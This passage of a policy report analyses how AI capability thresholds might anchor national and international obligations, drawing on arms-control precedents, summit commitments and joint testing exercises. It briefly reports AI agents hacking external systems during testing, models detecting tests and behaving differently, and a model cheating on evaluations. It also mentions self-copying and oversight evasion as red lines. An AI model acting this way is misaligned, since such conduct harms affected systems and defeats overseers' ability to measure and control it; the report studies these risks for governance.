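- An independent committee of the board oversees everything and receives the reports.

The Accord has no trigger based on compute, revenue or capability. It covers only the companies that signed it, and its commitments are not legally binding. DeepSeek and small American developers have made no such commitments. But the Accord applies during training, which matters after July.

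CNA reported that the companies and the government set dates at a meeting on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company should form its internal team, hire its outside auditor and announce a process for its controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards in place, and the companies aim for their board committees to have held the first compliance reviews.

These dates are easy to check, but the quality of the audits will be harder to judge. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common auditor appointed by the government and no single testing method. For the review of the July attack, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The alert that staff had decided not to act on came on 27 June, ten days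 before that period began. Careful outside reviewers can still miss an important decision if the company chooses the dates they examine. Nothing in the four layers seems to prevent that.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards. Crowell & Moring warns that this may raise antitrust concerns and notes that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. A law that set the same standards would reduce that risk, because the companies would no longer be agreeing on them with each other.

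### Anthropic and the Pentagon

One dispute in 2026 was almost entirely about purpose. The Defense Department was already using Anthropic's models and wanted terms that allowed all lawful uses. Anthropic accepted most military work but insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved.

The department said it did not intend to use the models for either purpose, and that the law already limited what it could do. It objected to a supplier having a veto. On this view, the military answers to elected leaders and the courts for how it uses force, and a company does not answer to them in the same way. A commander in a crisis should not have to worry about whether a vendor's terms of use cover the operation.

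Anthropic argued that "lawful" was too weak a limit because the law had not caught up with AI. Agencies can legally buy a lot of data about people's movements and browsing, and a model can combine these scattered records into a detailed picture of almost anyone. Surveillance could therefore expand enormously without any new law. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly because it thought current models weren't reliable enough, and it thought a supplier should be free to refuse unsafe uses of its product.

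Neither side gave way. Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers an adversary might use to sabotage military systems, and Anthropic sued. OpenAI soon reached its own agreement with the department.

A capability test couldn't have settled the dispute, because the two sides mostly agreed on what the models could do. They disagreed about who should decide which purposes were acceptable. The department has the better claim to decide military policy, but a supplier's judgment about its own product's reliability is relevant evidence. A legislature could have settled the surveillance question for every supplier at once, whereas if one company refuses, the customer can go to another.

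Compliance with either line would also have been hard to check. A request to combine a set of records looks much the same whether they cover foreign suspects or ordinary Americans, and a company can see little of what happens on classified networks. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors can at least compare a stock of chemicals with its stated purpose.

### The boundaries compared

The table sets these boundaries beside capability-based designation.

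| Boundary | What it catches | What it misses | What somebody has to verify |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful act | Crimes committed with any model, however weak | Irreversible harm until it has happened; attacks that nobody intended | Who did it and, for most crimes, what they intended |
| Purpose | Forbidden uses, even by a trusted customer | Users who lie; agents that do something other than their task | What happens inside the user's own systems |
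| User | People and companies on a list, or those who fail vetting | Unknown criminals; mistakes by trusted insiders; anyone with downloaded weights | Identity and ownership, with regular updates |
| Developer | Careless testing, weak security and unreleased models at large companies | Small developers; people who modify open-weight models | Spending or revenue, then whether the company's procedures work |
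| Capability | Models with a dangerous ability, whoever built them | Careless handling of any model; abilities that testers fail to bring out | Test results, again after each material change |

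## Could capability thresholds anchor international obligations?

Each of these boundaries works inside one legal system. The European Commission can fine a company, and an American court can enforce a state law. No similar authority has power over both the United States and China. If they agreed to restrain models with some dangerous ability, each would have to judge for itself whether the other was complying.

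An obligation between states that rests on a threshold therefore needs five things:

- a definition that every party reads in the same way;
- a measurement whose result every party accepts;
- a means of checking for a party that doesn't trust the others;
- a way to revise the line as technology changes;
- a stated consequence for whatever crosses it.

Arms control has several older capability thresholds for testing this list. All of them use physical quantities, and each has had problems with at least one item on the list.

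### Missiles, drones and the 300 km line

The Missile Technology Control Regime, which the G7 countries set up in 1987 and which now has 35 members, limits exports of missiles and drones. Its strictest category covers any complete system that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. A simple early nuclear warhead weighed about 500 kg, and 300 km was roughly the distance a country would need to strike an enemy in a compact region such as the Middle East. Members apply a presumption of refusal to exports in this category.

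The regime classifies missiles by what they could do rather than by their advertised performance. A rocket sold as carrying 700 kg for 250 km might carry 500 kg for 310 km, which would put it in the category, so officials have to calculate the trade-off between payload and range. Manufacturers have learned to design missiles that fall just short of both thresholds. Russia's export version of the Iskander carries 480 kg for 280 km, while the Russian army's own version has a range of up to about 500 km. The hypothetical AI company that stopped training at 9.9 × 10^24 operations also stayed just below a threshold.

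Drones fitted the thresholds badly. The American Reaper can carry about 1,700 kg and fly far more than 300 km, so it fell into the same category as a ballistic missile, although it is a slow aircraft that returns after its mission. The United States wanted to sell it, and China, which is not a member, was selling similar drones. Members change the rules only by consensus, which the United States could not get. In July 2020 it announced that it would treat drones slower than 800 km/h as if they belonged to the less restricted category. In September 2025 it went further and said it would review such sales much as it reviews sales of crewed aircraft.

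Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime agreed on how far a Reaper drone flies. The problem was that the regime's definition assumed anything with that range was a missile, and its revision procedure was too rigid to correct this. The regime also has no inspectors or penalties, so when one member interprets the rule differently, the others can only complain.

### The 20% line for uranium

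The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material, calls uranium "highly enriched" if at least 20% of it is the isotope uranium-235. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, and weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90%.

Nothing sudden happens at 20%. The mass needed for a chain reaction falls smoothly as enrichment rises, from nearly 800 kg for a bare sphere at 20% to about 50 kg at weapons grade. Enrichment is also mostly finished by the time uranium reaches the line. Making 1 kg of 90% uranium from natural uranium takes about 193 units of separation work, the standard measure of effort in an enrichment plant. Starting from uranium already at 20%, it takes about 12. (The exact figures depend on how much uranium-235 the plant leaves in its waste.)

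In 2024 a group of physicists that included Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb, argued in *Science* that the 20% line is too high, because a few hundred kilograms of uranium enriched to just below it could make a usable bomb. They suggested a limit of 10 to 12% instead.

The line has lasted for decades anyway, partly because crossing it has mild consequences. A state without nuclear weapons may enrich uranium to any level for peaceful purposes if it accepts inspections. Above 20%, the IAEA aims to detect the loss of 25 kg of uranium-235 within a month, and below it, the loss of 75 kg within a year. If the line is slightly misplaced, inspections are only somewhat too frequent or too infrequent.

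Even a perfect measurement depends on access. With access to Iran's 60% uranium, inspectors could have measured its enrichment in an afternoon, but for months after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment sites in June 2025, they could not verify where it was.

### The missile that ended a treaty

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 km, and destroyed 2,692 of them. The treaty defined a new ballistic missile's range as the greatest distance it had flown in a test, and a new cruise missile's range as the greatest distance it could fly in its standard design mode before running out of fuel.

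Each side could easily check the rule for ballistic missiles by following the other's test flights with radar and satellites. But the rule was also easy to exploit. Russia flew its RS-26 about 5,800 km in one test in 2012, which made it an intercontinental missile outside the treaty. It then tested the missile at about 2,000 km, which was legal under the treaty's wording.

The cruise missile rule was closer to the real danger but harder to apply, and the treaty's last dispute was about a cruise missile, the 9M729. The treaty allowed states to test sea- and air-launched missiles at any range from a fixed launcher on land. According to US intelligence, Russia flew the 9M729 well beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 km from a mobile one. Together, the tests gave Russia a mobile ground-launched missile with a forbidden range, although no single test had openly broken the rule.

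Russia first denied that the 9M729 missile existed, then said its range was 480 km. In January 2019 it displayed the missile's container and launcher in Moscow. American officials did not attend, because a static display could not show the missile's range. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, and its Special Verification Commission included only the parties, so it had no neutral member to settle the dispute. The United States left the treaty in August 2019. In October 2025 Reuters reported, citing a Ukrainian military source, that a 9M729 had flown more than 1,200 km to a target in Ukraine.

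Negotiators writing a rule about AI models face the same choice as the INF negotiators did. They can count only what testers have seen a model do, which others can check but a developer can influence by choosing easy tests. Or they can count what the model could do with full effort, which is what matters to a hospital under attack, but the parties will disagree about what counts as full effort.

### What a physical quantity offers

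AI capabilities are harder to measure reliably than uranium. Inspectors can split a uranium sample among several laboratories, and the results will agree closely unless someone makes a mistake. Two teams testing the same AI model can get scores 37 points apart if they use different software, as happened with GPT-6 Astra. The model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

A physical quantity also keeps the same relation to danger over time. A bomb needs as much 20% uranium today as it did in 1960, whereas the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability has been halving about every eight months. The United States raised its limit on supercomputer exports almost a thousandfold in ten years for a related reason.

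Radar can track a missile from outside the country that fired it, but satellites cannot detect a model's capabilities. They can detect a large data centre, its cooling equipment and its power supply, which is the main reason compute appeals to people who write treaties.

Finally, testing a model may reveal dangerous knowledge in a way that weighing uranium does not. A test of whether a model can give useful help with a pathogen may produce that help, and the person who grades it needs to know the right answer.

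### What ministers agreed in Seoul

Governments came closest to agreeing on a threshold for dangerous AI abilities at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), 27 countries, including the United States, and the European Union planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations". They also planned to define the abilities that could cause such risks, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

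The statement names two dangerous abilities an AI model could have. One is meaningfully helping non-state actors develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. The other is evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. It does not mention cyberattacks, although they are the only danger for which the US government later set up its own test.

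The ministers' definition of the thresholds is also unsettled. The thresholds, like the definitions in US and EU law, concern risk without mitigations. But the ministers' criteria for assessing risk include safeguards, likely uses and how many people a model reaches. One minister could sign this text as a rule about what a model can do, and another as a rule about how a company deploys it.

The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit* describes the commitment as the first agreement by countries to develop shared risk thresholds. It adds that China, which is not on the list of signatories, took part in person.

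The day before, 16 companies had agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company sets the thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, with input from its home government where appropriate. In the extreme, a company that cannot keep the risks below its thresholds will not "develop or deploy a model or system at all". One signatory was Zhipu.ai, now called Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the open-weight model GLM-5.2. It accepted the idea of a threshold, although the Chinese government did not do so at the summit.

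The commitments require that someone be able to assess whether a company has crossed its thresholds, but they don't specify who. Companies must explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved. They may also change their approach if they publish their reasons, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its pledge to pause.

### Paris and Delhi

The proposals did not arrive on time. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, had urged governments to use the February 2025 Paris summit to start work on standard international thresholds. It pointed out that nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines already have internationally defined risk thresholds, which countries adopt through national rules or treaties.

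Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* reported that the summit ignored the promises made in Seoul. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, said participating organisations had to present company safety frameworks in hotels around the city, away from the main event.

The companies did somewhat better than the governments. After the February 2025 deadline, a civil society tracker found that six of the 16 had fully met their commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. A year later, several signatories still had not published the frameworks they had promised, as IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* notes.

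At that summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, the joint declaration left out frontier AI. The companies' new commitments covered sharing data on how people use AI and testing models in more languages. TIME quotes the White House official Michael Kratsios as saying, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The United States still endorsed the declaration, and Brookings (2026) reads the endorsement as a sign that Washington may support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal structures.

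The Seoul ministers produced a partial definition and a plan to measure, but they set no checks or consequences for states. The plan lapsed at the next meeting because nobody was obliged to continue it.

### Nine testing bodies, one exercise

The technical work went further than the diplomacy. Government institutes that test AI models formed an international network in 2024. The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has run joint tests to learn whether its members can measure models in the same way. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes the second exercise, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages.

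The third, published in July 2025, was the largest. It tested AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, and involved Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The United States and China were not among the participants.

One part of the testing described in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The researchers gave two models tasks in nine languages, with simulated tools. On malicious tasks, such as finding a fake passport, the agent passed only if it refused outright. Two other models judged the agents, and people then marked the same records. The researchers calculated how often a judge model and a person disagreed about whether the agent had passed.

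UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that its two automated judges disagreed with people at average rates of about 23% and 28%, and that the judges were more lenient than people in most languages. If a person would pass an agent on 40% of its tasks, a judge that differs on 23% of them could report anything from 17% to 63%. Two governments could therefore run the same test on the same model and disagree about whether it reached a 50% threshold because one used people to mark it and the other used an automated judge.

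People also disagree with each other. In a follow-up test published in June, Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) attribute some of the inconsistency between automated and human marking to different opinions about the task and its context.

The other part tested hacking, which is closer to a dangerous capability. Three members, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office, ran the tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). They used two public sets of hacking tasks and two open-weight models, and began with the same settings, including ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each institute then changed different settings to see which affected the results.

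One model did worse as testers increased the randomness of its answers, while the other hardly changed. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes, though UK AISI warns that this may not hold for stronger models. The most awkward finding for a treaty was that the models had run into bugs in their virtual computers on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks could still be solved another way, but a government could have cited the bugs to dispute a result.

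UK AISI's summary gives no figure for how closely the three institutes' scores agreed. The purpose was to improve methods, and the institutes said the results mattered less. The exercise therefore can't show whether rival governments would accept each other's scores. Even with friendly participants, models anyone could run, and no company that stood to lose from a high score, the institutes found many problems that a treaty commission would have to deal with.

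### A call for red lines

While governments moved away from thresholds, scientists and public figures asked for them. In September 2025, as the UN General Assembly met, more than 200 prominent people and over 70 organisations published the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on strongly enforced rules about what AI must never do.

Their examples include handing AI systems control of nuclear weapons, using AI for mass surveillance, and deploying systems that can copy themselves without human permission. The first two are uses of AI, and the third is a capability. A ban on AI control of nuclear launches would not require testing any model, and Presidents Biden and Xi had already affirmed in November 2024 that people should keep control of that decision. But neither country can inspect the other's command system, so the ban could be defined but not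 verified.

In Beijing in March 2024, a group of Chinese and Western scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, wrote red lines that were closer to capability thresholds. They said that no AI system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses, or substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. This is useful evidence that Chinese and Western experts can agree on wording. But "substantially" has the same weakness here as in the companies' frameworks, and a strict reader might say that models have already crossed the cyber line, since Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated takeover of a weakly defended network without help.

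With weeks left before the deadline, there was little sign of an agreement. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders on 19 November that the United States opposed global regulation of AI.

### Washington and Beijing

After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the White House nevertheless announced a U.S.-China dialogue on AI and a channel for the two governments to warn each other about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report.

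The two governments published separate texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints side by side. The White House version sets up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that would next meet by November, and the Chinese version calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference reflects Trump's wish to rename the technology and does no harm in a forum for exchanging views. But if a treaty set obligations for "superintelligence", lawyers on one side could claim that the word covered only systems more capable than any yet built.

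On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest their dialogue has come to discussing measurement.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* quotes Xi as asking for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, and says officials still had to settle the details of the incident channel. Both sides promised more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, but they announced no major breakthrough. Days earlier, Washington had tightened restrictions on Chinese companies' access to American chips.

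### Secrets, inspectors and light testing

A secret threshold can't be part of a treaty, because a state can't promise to stay below a number it doesn't know. The threshold for a covered frontier model is classified, and the United States is unlikely to show it to China. Much of the test material, such as working attacks on software, is also too sensitive to share.

From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a similar problem in nuclear inspection. They developed equipment that could confirm that a sealed container held plutonium from a weapon without revealing the weapon's design. The instrument checked a few agreed properties, such as whether the plutonium exceeded a minimum mass, and showed only a green or a red light. Engineers built prototypes, but the states never put the system into use.

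An AI version might run sealed tasks from both countries on a model and report only how many the model solved. But that count would hide cheating of the kind METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol. To catch it, inspectors would have to read the records, which would reveal something about the tasks.

Testers also need the model without its safeguards. Leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so the British and American institutes could test Kimi K3 without Chinese permission. The strongest American models are closed, so Chinese testers would need permission. An exchange of test results would therefore require much more from American companies, which would worry about theft.

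Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a factory can cover equipment and switch off computers before inspectors enter, provided it shows in some other way that it is complying. An AI developer could similarly let inspectors send requests to a model on the developer's own servers without giving them a copy. The inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the weights (a short code that changes if any part of the file changes) and later compare it with that of the model on sale. This would show whether the company had swapped models, but it would not detect a model the company had never declared.

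Each state also has a reason to test its own models lightly. Thorough testing may delay a product that brings the state money and military advantage, while the added safety benefits everyone. Suppose light testing gets a model to market three months sooner. If foreign inspectors re-test one model in five and detect light testing in 70% of those re-tests, they catch 14% of cheats. To deter cheating, the penalty would have to be at least as bad as a delay of about 21 months (3 ÷ 0.14). If inspectors re-tested every model, a penalty equivalent to a little over four months would be enough (3 ÷ 0.7). Inspection therefore works much better when the category is small enough for inspectors to re-test every model in it.

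### Treaties that count only compute

Several people who have drafted AI treaties decided not to rely on capability tests. The main provision of a 2023 draft by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil is a worldwide cap on training compute. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published a more detailed draft. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of those above 10^22. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility.

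The numbers are consistent with each other because, at the speed the European Commission assumes, 16 H100s would need about four years to reach 10^24 operations. An undeclared cluster below the limit would need even longer.

One of MIRI's reasons is that testers can examine a model only after somebody has built it, and MIRI thinks a superintelligent model might be too dangerous to build at all. The other is that countries that distrust each other can dispute capability results, whereas inspectors can count chips, and a handful of companies make nearly all the advanced chips.

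The draft treaty would limit compute and also restrict research into more efficient training, because better methods make any fixed compute limit obsolete. The research restriction is far harder to verify, since research can take place on a whiteboard.

The cap is a tenth of the EU's threshold, so it would ban the training of many models that nobody considers catastrophic. People who only want to keep powerful hacking tools from criminals will find this too crude. It makes sense for people who believe that general AI progress is itself the danger, because on that view even a harmless model above the cap adds to the danger.

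### Five designs against the five needs

| Design | Shared definition | Accepted measurement | Check by a distrustful party | Revision | Consequence it could carry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute line | Good, once the parties agree which operations to count | Records of chips and hours | Good for large data centres, poor for small or hidden ones | Needed often, since better methods make less compute go further | Notification and testing; a ban only if the parties accept stopping harmless models |
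| Shared test | As good as the list of tasks | Repeatable with a fixed set-up, which may understate the model | Requires access to the model without safeguards | Needed every few months, as models outgrow the tasks | Tighter security, delayed release |
| Developer's declaration | Each company has its own | The company's own tests | Almost none for capability | At the company's discretion | Exchange of information |
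| Incident triggers | Can be precise, such as an agent entering a foreign network | Computer logs | Good for the victim, if it notices | Seldom needed | Warning, explanation, suspension of the model involved |
| Layered scheme | Separate definitions for selection and decision | Compute first, then tests | Inspectors see only the selected models, and a panel rules on disputes | Separate timetables for each layer | Rises with the evidence |

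Declarations are more useful than the table suggests when they include facts that others can check. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) lists what a developer could report, including the dates of a training run, its expected compute, the location and energy source of the cluster, and how close the model may come to a risk threshold. A foreign government could check the location and energy supply against satellite images, but it would have to trust the developer's estimate of the model's capability.

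Incident triggers avoid most of the measurement problem. Veja reports that OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government portal as well as American government sites. Australia could ask for an explanation without knowing the model's score on any test, though it might need the developer's records to learn whose agents they were. Incident triggers also work only after the damage has begun.

### How a layered scheme might work

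A layered scheme would use training compute to select models for testing, test results to decide which to designate, and a panel to settle disputes. A developer would notify a joint body before starting any training run above an agreed number of operations, such as 10^26. Epoch AI forecasts 81 models above that threshold by the end of 2028, which inspectors could manage. A party could also nominate a model below the threshold if it had evidence of dangerous capability. This would cover a small specialised hacking model, but only if someone had noticed it.

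The host country would then test each selected model on its own territory, with foreign observers present. The parties would publish the kinds of task in advance, and each would contribute some sealed tasks. Documented successes on these tasks would place the model in the category, and an agreed number of failures would remove it. Designation would bring stronger protection of the weights, a commitment not to publish them, and a delay while vetted defenders use the model. A ban would be hard to justify on this evidence.

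Disputes would go to a panel with members from both sides and from neutral third countries, which the INF Treaty's commission did not include. The panel should answer narrow questions, such as whether a success was genuine, whether the testers had used the agreed budget, and whether the tested model was the one on sale. It would need a deadline of perhaps 30 days, and the model would stay in the category until the panel ruled.

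That default could tempt a state to challenge a rival's products just to delay them. The Chemical Weapons Convention guards against such abuse by letting its executive council stop a challenge inspection within 12 hours if three-quarters of its members consider the request frivolous or abusive. In practice, underuse has been the bigger problem, since no state had requested a challenge inspection by 2025. Governments may prefer complaining in public to using a procedure that their opponents could use against them, so verification should rely mainly on routine inspections.

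The EU already has something like these layers in its compute presumption, powers to evaluate models and scientific panel. But the Commission can order a company to cooperate and fine it if it refuses, whereas the strongest sanction under a treaty is usually that the other side stops complying too.

The scheme would not cover every danger. A group that retrained an open-weight model to write malware would use too little compute for anyone to notice. The testing that went wrong at OpenAI in July took place before any release, so the scheme would also need an incident trigger and containment rules for testing. Armed forces and intelligence agencies would probably insist on exempting their own models, as the EU's member states did, although those are the models a rival fears most. The ministers in Seoul wrote about weapons help for "non-state actors". An agreement limited to that danger and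 to loss of control has better prospects, because neither government wants a terrorist group to have such help or an agent to escape.

The United States and China could try out the measurement part before agreeing to the rest. Testers from each country could run the same published hacking tasks on the same Chinese open-weight model in their own laboratories, without sharing secrets or giving anyone access to a closed model. If the model solved a task about half the time, each side would need about 193 runs to estimate the difference between their success rates to within ten percentage points. The UK's institute estimates that a full run of its 32-step attack with DeepSeek V4-Pro costs $1.19, so 193 runs would cost each government about $230 in computing.
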